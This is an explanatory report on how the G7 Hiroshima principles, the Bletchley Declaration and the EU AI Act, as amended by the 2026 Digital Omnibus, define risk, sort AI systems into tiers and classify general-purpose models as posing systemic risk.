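# How the G7 Hiroshima principles, the Bletchley Declaration and the EU AI Act define and categorise AI risk

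## What does it mean to govern AI by risk?

Risk-based regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) imposes more legal duties on more dangerous systems. A spam filter carries few duties or none, while a system that helps a judge reach a verdict carries many. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024) found this approach in laws, bills and guidelines from the European Union (EU), Canada, Brazil, the United States and the Council of Europe, and called it the dominant strategy worldwide. It also found that lawmakers differ widely in what they mean by the approach.

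This report compares how three texts define and categorise AI risk. On 30 October 2023 the leaders of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the EU also taking part) issued the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023). It welcomed two G7 documents, the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* and the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (the Hiroshima Code). Two days later, countries at a summit in England agreed on a statement that the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) followed in June 2024. The EU has since amended it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force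 on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| Instrument | Date | Parties | Legal force | Whom it addresses | Its term for the AI it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Guiding Principles and Hiroshima Code | 30 October 2023 | The G7 | Voluntary | Organisations that develop the most advanced AI; the Principles add those that use it | "Advanced AI systems" |
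| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries, including China, and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Political statement, not binding | Governments first, then developers of frontier AI | "Frontier" AI |
| AI Act | 13 June 2024, amended 8 July 2026 | The EU | Binding law | Companies and public bodies that make, import, sell or professionally use AI in the EU, and some outside it | "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" |

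Only the AI Act defines risk. The other two texts use the word throughout and leave its meaning to the reader.

### Hazard, harm and risk

Suppose a doctor's practice installs an AI system that answers the telephone and sorts callers by urgency. The system sometimes mistakes an emergency for a minor complaint, such as a heart attack for indigestion. That tendency is the hazard, meaning a potential source of harm. The harm is the injury to a patient who is treated too late, and severity is how bad the injury is.

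Probability takes a little more work. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, usually goes by the name Guide 51. It makes the probability of harm depend on exposure to the hazard, on whether a hazardous event occurs, and on the chance of avoiding or limiting the damage. For the telephone system, say that one caller in 100 has a real emergency, that the software misses one emergency in 50, and that a nurse who reads through the list catches nine misses out of ten. Then

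1/100 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 1/50,000,

so one call in 50,000 is an emergency that everyone has overlooked. If the practice lets the nurse go, the figure rises to one in 5,000. The software, and so the hazard, is exactly what it was before.

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, illustrate the difference between hazard and risk with an ocean crossing. The ocean is the same hazard for everyone, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small on a liner. They wrote this as a rough equation, risk = hazard ÷ safeguards, and concluded that more safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero. Awareness of a hazard also counts as a safeguard, so a medical practice that knows its software is weak on chest pain is safer than one that doesn't.

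The AI Act puts the same idea into law. Point 2 of *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online text, defines risk by combining two things, the "probability of an occurrence of harm" and how severe the harm would be. The 2026 amendments did not change this definition, as the full marked-up Act in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

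The definition doesn't specify how to combine probability with severity, and harm is not among the 68 terms that the original Article 3 defines.

### Two losses with the same expected cost

The obvious way to combine the probability of a harm with its size is to multiply them, which gives the expected cost. An AI billing tool that serves 10,000 customers and has a 10% chance of costing each of them €1,000 has an expected cost of €1 million. So does an AI system inside a payment network that has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a €1 trillion loss.

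10,000 × 0.1 × €1,000 = €1 million

0.000001 × €1,000,000,000,000 = €1 million

The two are equal on this measure, so a regulator who relied on it would spend the same effort on each. In practice regulators don't do this, and I think most people would agree with them after considering what can happen in each case.

If the overcharges are independent of one another, close to 1,000 customers will lose money and the total will almost certainly be between €900,000 and €1.1 million. The company can set that sum aside and repay everyone. In the payment case, either nothing happens or a loss occurs that no company or insurer could cover, and no possible outcome costs €1 million. A duty to compensate the victims would be of little use in that case, so the regulator has to act beforehand.

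Kaplan and Garrick objected to "probability times consequence" on just this ground. They proposed to describe a risk as a list of triplets, each with a scenario, its probability and its consequence:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}

One can plot the list as a curve that shows, for every level of damage, the chance of suffering at least that much. For the billing tool, the curve stays near certainty almost up to €1 million and then drops to nearly zero. For the payment system, it starts at one in a million and stays there up to €1 trillion. The expected cost reduces each curve to a single number, which happens to be the same for both.

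The two probabilities also differ in reliability. The company can check its 10% figure against a month of bills, but nobody can check a one-in-a-million figure that way. If the true chance is one in 100,000, the expected cost is €10 million, and the mistake may never be discovered. Ebers notes that scholars usually keep the word "risk" for dangers with known probabilities and use "uncertainty" when no one can quantify the danger. Many worries about advanced AI belong under uncertainty. A list of scenarios can also miss one that no one has thought of, as critics complained about an early American study of reactor accidents. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding an "other" category to the list and estimating its probability like the rest. For a new technology, that estimate may be little better than a guess.

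Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), separates people's concerns about their own safety from "societal concerns", which arise over events that could kill many people at once. After such an event, the public may also lose confidence in the regulator and the government, however unlikely the event was and however good the precautions were. Multiplying likelihood by harm might still work if lost trust were counted as a cost, but someone would first have to put a price on it.

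### Harms without a unit

The two examples were easy to compare because both losses were in euros. Physical injuries are harder to compare, but safety regulators have ways to grade them. The UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) describes EU guidelines with four levels of severity, from injuries that need only first aid to lasting damage or death. The UK Government's *Managing risks to the public* also recommends monetary values for preventing a death, so officials can compare the cost of a safety measure with its benefit.

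Nothing comparable exists for rights. Suppose the telephone system understands some accents poorly, so callers with those accents wait longer. The practice can measure the medical part of the harm in minutes or missed diagnoses. But unequal treatment wrongs people even when no one's health suffers, and there is no accepted way to decide how many first-aid injuries equal one case of discrimination, or whether a thousand small breaches of privacy outweigh one wrongful arrest.

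Ebers, whose paper had support from the technology industry association CCIA Europe, argues that an act either violates a fundamental right or doesn't, so degrees of risk are a poor fit for rights. That seems too strong, since courts treat some violations as more serious than others, and Ebers grants that violations differ in scale and in the blame they deserve. Still, courts make that judgement case by case, after the violation, and it doesn't produce a unit that a company could use in a calculation before it sells a product.

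Kaplan and Garrick suggested keeping different kinds of damage on separate axes, which acknowledges that they are hard to compare but leaves the decision-maker to weigh them. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" does much the same. It lists death, serious damage to property and breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights, with no method for weighing one against another.

### The cycle, and who answers for it

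An organisation manages risk by repeatedly identifying, assessing, reducing, monitoring and reporting it for as long as a product is in use. ISO/IEC start by asking who will use the product, which of those users are vulnerable, and how users might predictably misuse it. For the telephone system, the answers would include callers who are deaf, panicking or very young, and a manager who begins to use the urgency scores to decide who gets a home visit. The organisation then assesses the risks by making estimates, like the one-in-50,000 figure above, and judging whether the result is tolerable.

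If it isn't, the practice has to reduce the risk and assess it again. Removing a danger is usually better than guarding against it. HSE gives the example of a flammable substance. A firm might decide not to store it, to store less of it, to switch to a safer one or, failing all that, to store it better. The practice could route every mention of chest pain straight to a person, which would reduce the risk more than a recorded warning would. There is always some residual risk, and someone has to decide whether to accept it.

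Monitoring begins once the system is in use, because the estimates may be wrong. The practice could compare its call records with hospital admissions and count the missed emergencies. Reporting means telling the supplier, the authorities or the public about any problems found.

A company could do all of this conscientiously in private, but outsiders would have to take its word for it. Accountability means that a named person or organisation must show what was done and answer for the result. British safety law is a clear model, which HSE traces to the principle that those who create a risk at work are responsible for protecting others from it. Where an accident could have severe consequences, the operator often has to write and submit a "safety case" to the regulator, setting out the dangers and the measures against them.

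The three AI instruments differ sharply in what they require and who checks it. The AI Act attaches duties to defined roles, above all the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it professionally. Public authorities check compliance. The G7 ask developers to document their tests and publish reports on their systems, and promised tools to monitor whether they do. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* dates the first public reports to 22 April 2025, with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that filed them. The governments at Bletchley only "encourage" developers to be transparent and accountable about their plans.

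### Where the approach came from

The AI Act's definition of risk is much older than the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), which covers medical devices, has the same sentence except for the word "an". Electropedia's *risk* (2013), an entry in an online dictionary of electrical engineering, traces the wording back to the 1999 edition of Guide 51. By 2024 engineers had been using the definition for 25 years, mostly for things that can physically harm people.

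That history explains why rights are hard to fit into the EU AI Act's definition of risk. ISO/IEC define harm as injury to people's health or damage to property or the environment. The Act kept the ISO/IEC formula for risk but dropped the definition of harm, and its Article 1 widened the list of things to protect to include fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The routine of identifying, assessing and treating risks also comes from general management standards. ISO (2009) published a common vocabulary for it that any organisation can use. European digital law had adopted the approach before the AI Act. The privacy professionals' association IAPP (2024) points to the EU's data protection regulation, under which safeguards depend on how risky the handling of personal data is.

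For AI in particular, the common source is the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. It contains the OECD's AI Principles, the first AI standard agreed between governments. They aren't binding, but 47 jurisdictions, including the EU, endorse them, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. The Principles call for systematic risk management in every phase of an AI system's life. In 2024 the OECD moved that passage under the heading "Accountability".

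Two of the three instruments draw directly on the OECD's work. Both Hiroshima documents build on the OECD Principles by name, and the AI Act adopted the OECD's updated definition of an AI system, as the OECD (2024) reported to its own Council. The Bletchley Declaration doesn't mention the OECD, but an indirect influence seems likely. Its phrase "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" is close to the OECD's language, and the G20, which includes China and India, had welcomed principles drawn from the OECD text in 2019.

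### Rules that apply whatever the risk

A speed limit applies equally to a skilled driver on an empty road and a poor one in heavy traffic, while a duty to drive with care requires more or less of the driver as conditions change. British safety law contains both types of rule, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) distinguishes absolute duties from those that hold only "so far as is reasonably practicable". Lawmakers add this qualification because nobody can guarantee perfect safety and they want the effort to match the danger.

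The EU's case for a risk-based AI Act is similar. Its treaties require that legislation go no further than its purpose demands, and Ebers reads the risk-based approach as a way to follow that principle while focusing limited attention on the worst dangers. But someone has to judge the danger in advance, often with little evidence. A fixed rule avoids that judgement, is easier to check, and protects individuals whose harm an average would hide, but it burdens harmless uses as well as dangerous ones.

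The AI Act combines bans with tiered duties. It bans a short list of practices, some with exceptions, and a company cannot escape a ban by showing that it carries out the practice carefully. For other AI systems, the duties depend on the tier the Act assigns them to.

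## Which AI uses does the EU AI Act ban, regulate or leave alone?

Under the AI Act, a system's tier depends mostly on what the system is for. A provider can work out the tier by answering five questions:

1. Does Article 5 ban the practice?
2. Is the system a product, or a safety component of a product, for which EU law already requires an outside assessment (Article 6(1) and Annex I)?
3. Does the provider intend the system for a use on the list in Annex III (Article 6(2))?
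4. If so, is the system's part in that use so minor that Article 6(3) exempts it?
5. Does Article 50 require the provider or deployer to tell people that AI is involved?

Systems in such products are high-risk, and so are systems with a listed use unless the exemption applies. Article 50 adds transparency duties that can apply whether or not a system is high-risk. A system that triggers none of these rules belongs to the minimal tier. General-purpose AI models, on which many systems run, have separate rules.

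Much of the practical detail comes from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which came out on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the legal deadline. According to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final text by the end of the year. No final text appears to have come out by early December. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but they show how the Commission would decide borderline cases.

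### Bans with conditions

Eight bans have applied since February 2025. They cover:

- manipulating people through subliminal or deceptive techniques, if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to
- exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation, under the same condition about harm
- scoring people on their behaviour or personality, if the score leads to treatment that is out of proportion or unrelated to the setting the data came from
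- predicting that someone will commit a crime from a profile or personality traits alone
- building face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or CCTV
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data, such as measurements of the face or voice, to infer someone's race, politics, union membership, beliefs or sexual orientation
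- identifying people live in public places from biometric data for law enforcement, with exceptions.

Most of these bans have conditions, so a small change in the facts can move a system to another tier. An employer may not use cameras to judge whether call-centre staff are cheerful. If a shop uses the same system on its customers, the system is high-risk but not banned, although data protection law may still forbid it. It also matters whether the system uses biometric data. According to the European Commission, software that infers emotions from how someone types does, but software that judges an article's tone from its words does not.

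The ban on live identification by police works more like a licensing scheme. Police may use the technology to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. National law has to allow it, and a judge or independent authority has to approve each use. In an emergency, officers can start first and request approval within 24 hours, but if it is refused they must stop at once and delete the results.

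The approving authority considers how serious, likely and widespread the harm would be if the system were not used, and how using it would affect everyone's rights. It therefore assesses risk case by case, even though the European Commission's *AI Act* overview labels this tier "unacceptable risk". The bans on manipulation and exploitation also require case-by-case judgement, because they apply where harm is only "reasonably likely".

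### Intimate images and child sexual abuse material

The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), made that judgement much more important. It banned systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The Commission's overview counts these as a single ninth ban, although the Act lists them separately.

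The ban on intimate material doesn't cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, or pictures of partly nude people that show no intimate parts. It also allows someone to change the background of an existing intimate picture, as long as the edit doesn't expose more of the body or alter the sexual activity shown. The ban on child sexual abuse material exempts people with a legal right to generate it, such as investigators and those who test a system's safeguards.

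A general-purpose image tool that can draw a convincing human body can often draw a naked one. Lawmakers did not want to stop developers from building that capability, so they wrote separate tests for those who supply a system and those who use it.

A provider breaks the ban if it supplies a system for the purpose of making such material. It also breaks the ban if three things are true of a system meant for something else:

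- the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome"
- a user can obtain it without significant technical modification
- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

Suppose three companies build image editors on the same underlying model. The first advertises its editor as a way to undress people in photographs without their consent. The EU AI Act bans this editor because of its purpose. The second sells an ordinary photo editor with no filters, and anyone can repeatedly get a realistic nude of a colleague by typing a simple request. The Act bans this editor too, even though the company did not intend that use. The third sells the same photo editor as the second but blocks such requests, checks the pictures before users see them and closes the accounts of people who evade the filters. Its editor is lawful if those measures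 work well enough.

The two photo editors have the same capability and differ only in their safeguards. The ban here follows Kaplan and Garrick's rough equation, in which risk is hazard divided by safeguards. This is an exception to the general rule that a company can't escape an Article 5 ban by being careful.

How good must the safeguards be? Under the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the law, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Providers have to allow for foreseeable tricks that get around the filters. There is no numerical threshold. If users of a popular service make 10,000 such requests a day and the filters stop 99.9% of them, then

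10,000 × 0.001 = 10

images still get through every day, and each may show a real person. A regulator could call that state of the art or call it unreliable. The answer may also change over time, because a company that leaves its filters alone while the rest of the industry improves could end up with a banned product.

Misuse is even harder to prevent with models that anyone can download, since the provider can't close accounts or watch for misuse. The recitals therefore require only corrective measures that are reasonable given how the provider released the system.

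A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the material. Producing an image by accident doesn't break it, and neither does using a poorly protected tool for lawful work. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for purely personal reasons, so someone who makes such an image privately is subject to criminal law instead, and the AI Act can be enforced only against the supplier.

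Both bans began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Companies that break them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). A day later, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge enforcement, but sites made to undress people are the easiest cases under the new rule. Harder cases, about the quality of a general tool's filters, are still to come.

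### AI inside regulated products

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU safety laws for products such as lifts, toys, gas appliances and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under this route if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks the product against the legal requirements. The AI Act relies on these existing laws to grade how dangerous a product is.

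A component can be a safety component because of its purpose or because its failure could be dangerous. The European Commission gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Its purpose is to save energy, but it is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide or an explosion. AI that learns a household's routine and sets the heating schedule is not a safety component if the worst result of a fault is a cold room or a larger bill.

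Under the draft, software that times the closing of lift doors also qualifies, even if the manufacturer only wanted the lift to run efficiently, because a malfunction could injure someone. A lane assistant that could steer a car into a collision qualifies too, but a music recommender in a connected toy doesn't.

The Omnibus changed the definition of a safety component because lawmakers feared that the old one would make too many systems high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The new Article 6(1a) excludes AI that companies use only for non-safety purposes such as convenience, efficiency or quality control. But under Article 6(1b), this exclusion does not cover any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

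The gas appliance would still be high-risk after the amendment, because Article 6(1b) covers it, and the heating scheduler was unlikely to count as high-risk even under the old wording. The new wording mostly gives manufacturers more certainty about cases that the Commission would probably have decided the same way without it.

The Act may have one real gap, concerning property. Its definition of a safety component covers danger to "persons or property", while Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. On a literal reading, Article 6(1a) might exclude an efficiency tool that could ruin an expensive appliance but couldn't hurt anyone, and Article 6(1b) wouldn't bring it back in. Courts have not yet ruled on this.

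Article 6(1c) narrows the other condition. If a product needs an outside assessment only because it might cause radio interference, that assessment no longer makes the AI inside it high-risk.

Even where the condition applies, an outside assessor may never see the product, because some laws let a manufacturer do its own assessment if it follows official technical standards. In the Commission's draft, a toy's AI safety component stays in the high-risk tier even if the manufacturer chooses that option. The classification depends on how the product law treats that kind of product, whichever procedure the manufacturer chooses. The Omnibus adds that high-risk AI doesn't by itself require the manufacturer to hire an outside assessor.

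The Omnibus also moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, alongside sectors such as cars and aviation. AI in these products can still be high-risk, but most of the duties have to come from the sector's own law. The draft gives the example of a camera system that stops a factory robot when a person comes near. The Commission must now add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. For products that stay in Section A, the Commission can lift individual AI Act duties where the product law protects people at least as well.

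### The eight areas in Annex III

Many systems that could seriously affect someone's life are not part of any physical product. Annex III lists specific uses of such systems in eight areas.

| Area | Example of a high-risk use |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Matching faces on CCTV recordings against a database |
| Critical infrastructure | Acting as a safety component in the supply of water, gas or electricity |
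| Education and vocational training | Scoring exams |
| Employment | Sorting the CVs of job applicants |
| Essential private and public services | Calculating a person's credit score |
| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Helping officials examine asylum applications |
| Justice and democratic processes | Assisting a judge with a case |

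A system used in one of these areas is high-risk only if its particular use is on the list. The biometrics entry doesn't cover a border gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo, because the gate only verifies identity. It does cover the gate if it also checks the face against a criminal database. Credit scoring is high-risk when it assesses a person, but not when it assesses a company from its balance sheet.

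A system's category can even depend on whom its user is acting for. An accounting firm that looks for money laundering because the law requires it to is acting for itself, so the European Commission would not classify its software under law enforcement. The software could fall under law enforcement if the police delegated the task to the firm.

The classification depends on the "intended purpose", which means the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This gives providers some control over their system's tier, which the draft guidelines are meant to limit. Under the draft, a general-purpose assistant is high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the sales material shows the assistant ranking job applicants. This could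 affect many chatbots if the final guidelines keep it.

Customers can also change an AI system's classification. A company that turns a general chatbot into a recruitment tool may become the provider of a high-risk system and take on a provider's duties.

Human supervision doesn't directly affect whether a use is on the list. The nurse at the doctor's practice made an overlooked emergency ten times less likely, but adding a nurse doesn't take the system out of the high-risk tier, because its purpose is still the same. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

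Annex III lists uses that are presumed dangerous, without measuring the risk of each individual system. The provider assesses the actual probability and severity of harm later. This makes a system's tier easier to predict and stops a company from using optimistic estimates to avoid it. However, a carefully built system and a careless one start with the same duties.

### Small tasks and the profiling rule

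Article 6(3) makes an exception to this presumption for systems that play only a minor part in a decision. A system needs to meet only one of the article's four conditions. The examples below follow the Commission's draft.

| Exempt task | Probably exempt | Probably not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents in a visa file "useful" or "less useful" |
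| Improving work that a person has finished | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Comparing completed benefit decisions for quality control | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
| Preparing for an assessment | Finding the relevant legal provisions for an official | Recommending how to decide a particular case |

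The distinction depends on whether the system could affect the substance of the decision. Sorting applications by grade only organises them, but labelling a document "less useful" might lead an official to skip a page that would have got the application approved, even though the official still makes the decision.

A system that meets one of the conditions faces no further test of how dangerous it is. Under the draft, the conditions should be read narrowly because some risk may remain. A company also cannot avoid the high-risk category by splitting a hiring tool into small modules that each do a harmless procedural task. If the modules' combined output influences the choice of candidate, the whole arrangement is high-risk. The same applies to AI agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose.

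A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling, a term from EU data protection law, means the automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. The exemption is for systems that leave evaluation to people, and a system that profiles does some of it itself. Even if its score is only one page in an applicant's file, the official who reads the file sees a judgement the system has made about the applicant.

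The rule applies even when a system profiles someone other than the applicant. A company that uses AI to check whether its hiring decisions depart from past practice could qualify for the exemption for detecting patterns, but it loses the exemption if the system also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who did the interviews. A customs system that judges the risk of a shipment from its route and contents is not profiling, because it evaluates goods. Merely grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling either.

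Many of the uses in Annex III are ways of evaluating people, such as credit scoring, CV sorting and predicting reoffending. The exemption will rarely cover these uses and will mainly apply to the clerical work around them.

The provider decides whether its own system is exempt. If it decides that the system is exempt, it has to record its reasons before the system goes on sale and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can demand the record, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register, because without it the authorities would have trouble finding the systems that providers had exempted.

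### What makes a use dangerous

The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new law, and Article 7 lists eleven criteria for doing so. These criteria are the closest the Act comes to explaining why some uses are high-risk.

The Commission must consider what the system is for, how many people use it, how much harm it could do and to how many people, and whether it has already hurt anyone. It must also consider how independently the system acts and whether a person can override it. It must look at the data the system uses, especially sensitive personal data, and at whether existing laws prevent harm or give victims a remedy. It must also count the system's benefits in its favour.

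The remaining criteria in Article 7 cover the affected person's dependence on the outcome, the imbalance of power, and whether the outcome can be reversed. A music app and a bank's credit model might both be wrong about one user in 20. The listener can skip the song or delete the app, but the loan applicant can't opt out of the bank's decision, knows far less than the bank about how it was made, and may lose a house before anyone corrects the error. Under Article 7, harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easy to reverse.

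These criteria fit many of the listed uses well, since pupils, job applicants, asylum seekers and suspects all depend on an institution that has more power than they do. However, Article 7 gives no weights or formula for them, so the Commission has to decide how much benefit makes up for a given degree of dependence.

The Commission takes into account whether a human can override the system when it judges a whole kind of use, but this doesn't count when a provider classifies its own system. The rules differ because the Commission has little to gain from a lenient answer, while a provider would save money by claiming that someone is always watching.

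The Commission can add a use to the list only if it falls within one of the eight existing areas and its risk is at least equal to that of the systems already listed. An AI companion that makes lonely people dependent on it may satisfy many of the criteria, but the Commission couldn't create a ninth area for it. Parliament and the member states would have to amend the Act, as they did for intimate images. The Commission can remove a use only if it finds that the use no longer poses any significant risk and that removing it wouldn't lower the overall level of protection.

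### Transparency duties and the minimal tier

Article 50 deals mostly with deception. Providers must design chatbots and telephone systems so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that other software can detect. Deployers must tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them, and must disclose deep fakes. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. There are exceptions, including some for law enforcement.

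These duties started on 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus did not postpone them in general (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The Commission had published guidelines on them only on 20 July (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). Providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. The maximum fine for failing to mark it is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, less than half the maximum for breaking a ban.

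The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, shows the tiers as a pyramid with transparency below high risk. This is a little misleading, because a system can belong to both levels. For example, an AI interviewer that questions job applicants and scores their answers is high-risk and must also make clear that it is a machine.

The Act barely regulates the bottom tier of the pyramid, "minimal-to-no risk", which the timeline describes as not regulated. Articles 5, 6 and 50 impose no duties for spam filters or most smart thermostats. But Article 4 requires providers and deployers of any AI system to support their staff's knowledge of AI. Before the Omnibus, they had to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of that knowledge, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up Act shows. Data protection and consumer law also still apply.

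The name "minimal risk" is more reassuring than it should be, because nobody has to show that a system's risk is minimal before it goes in that tier. For example, a system that scores small companies for loans could bankrupt a sound business through a simple error, but it would still be in the minimal tier because the credit-scoring entry in Annex III covers only natural persons, not companies.

### When the high-risk duties begin

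The bans and transparency duties already apply, but the duties for high-risk systems do not. The Omnibus postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply to uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in products covered by Annex I from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the relevant cut-off date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. This exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid major redesigns, even though a redesign is often how a software company fixes a safety problem.

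Several dates could apply to the telephone system at the doctor's practice. Callers should already know that they are talking to a machine. If the system counts as classifying emergency calls or triaging emergency patients, it falls under Annex III and its high-risk duties begin in December 2027. If it is high-risk only as a medical device, they begin in August 2028. They may never begin if a private supplier sells the first copy before the cut-off and does not change the design.

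## When does a general-purpose model pose "systemic risk" in EU law?

The company that sold the doctor's practice its telephone system probably didn't train the language model inside it. It may rent the model from a large developer, whose other customers use it to write software, summarise contracts or help children with homework. The model has no single intended purpose, so it can't be classified using the five questions that sort AI systems into tiers.

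The AI Act therefore has a second scheme for general-purpose AI models, which grades them by what they can do and how widely they spread. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models "with systemic risk" have further duties. Both schemes can apply to one product. The telephone system could be high-risk while the model inside it has systemic risk, and each company would be responsible for its own part.

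### The definition of systemic risk

Article 3(65) sets three conditions for a systemic risk. Suppose a new model can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs that exploit them.

A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model's hacking ability qualifies if weaker models don't have it. Giving people the wrong opening hours for their local shop isn't a systemic risk, even if it affects millions of people, because much weaker models do it too.

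The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". The Act refers to the market because the EU passed it mainly under its power to regulate the internal market. The impact can come from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. Attacks on hospitals would count even if only a few hundred people used the model, and they would count before any had happened if they were reasonably foreseeable.

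Finally, the risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning from the developer to the companies that build products on the model and on to their customers. If 400 companies build on the hacking model, all 400 products may inherit its ability. A fault that one company adds to its own product doesn't spread this way.

The Act sets no figure for how large a "significant" impact is or how many products make up "scale". The European Commission's *Recital 110* page gives examples instead, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and damage to democratic processes. Some of the wording comes from earlier international work. The recital also links systemic risk to a model's autonomy, its access to tools, how the provider releases it and how easily someone could remove its safeguards.

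### The same phrase in the Digital Services Act

EU law already used the term "systemic risk" for online platforms. The Digital Services Act of 2022 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services. The act doesn't define the term but lists risks including illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health and children.

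The Digital Services Act and the AI Act differ mainly in what triggers their duties. The Digital Services Act imposes them on a platform with 45 million users even if its technology is ordinary, while the AI Act can impose them on a model before anyone has used it. A crude image generator on a huge platform may therefore be a systemic risk under the Digital Services Act but not under the AI Act.

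Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, shows why the difference matters. The Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act in January 2026, after manipulated sexual images and possible child sexual abuse material appeared there, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Making such images doesn't require one of the world's most capable models, but X gave them a large audience. The Commission also could not enforce the AI Act's rules on models until August 2026.

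The AI Act and the Digital Services Act overlap when a platform builds a model into its service. Under a recital of the AI Act, a provider that follows the Digital Services Act's risk rules is then presumed to have met the matching duties for the model, unless significant systemic risks emerge that those rules don't cover, such as the model helping someone make a weapon.

### How a model enters the category

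Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is classed as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but neither route involves estimating these or requires anyone to find a systemic risk first. Classification depends on the hazard a model presents, and safeguards are considered later.

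The standard is also relative. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, explains that the category covers the most advanced models "at that point in time" and those with an equivalent impact, so the models it includes may change. If this year's best model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and next year's best model is far more capable, this year's model may no longer match the most advanced ones even though it is still just as dangerous.

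Article 51(2) partly corrects for this with a fixed threshold. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. A model above the threshold stays above it even as later models improve.

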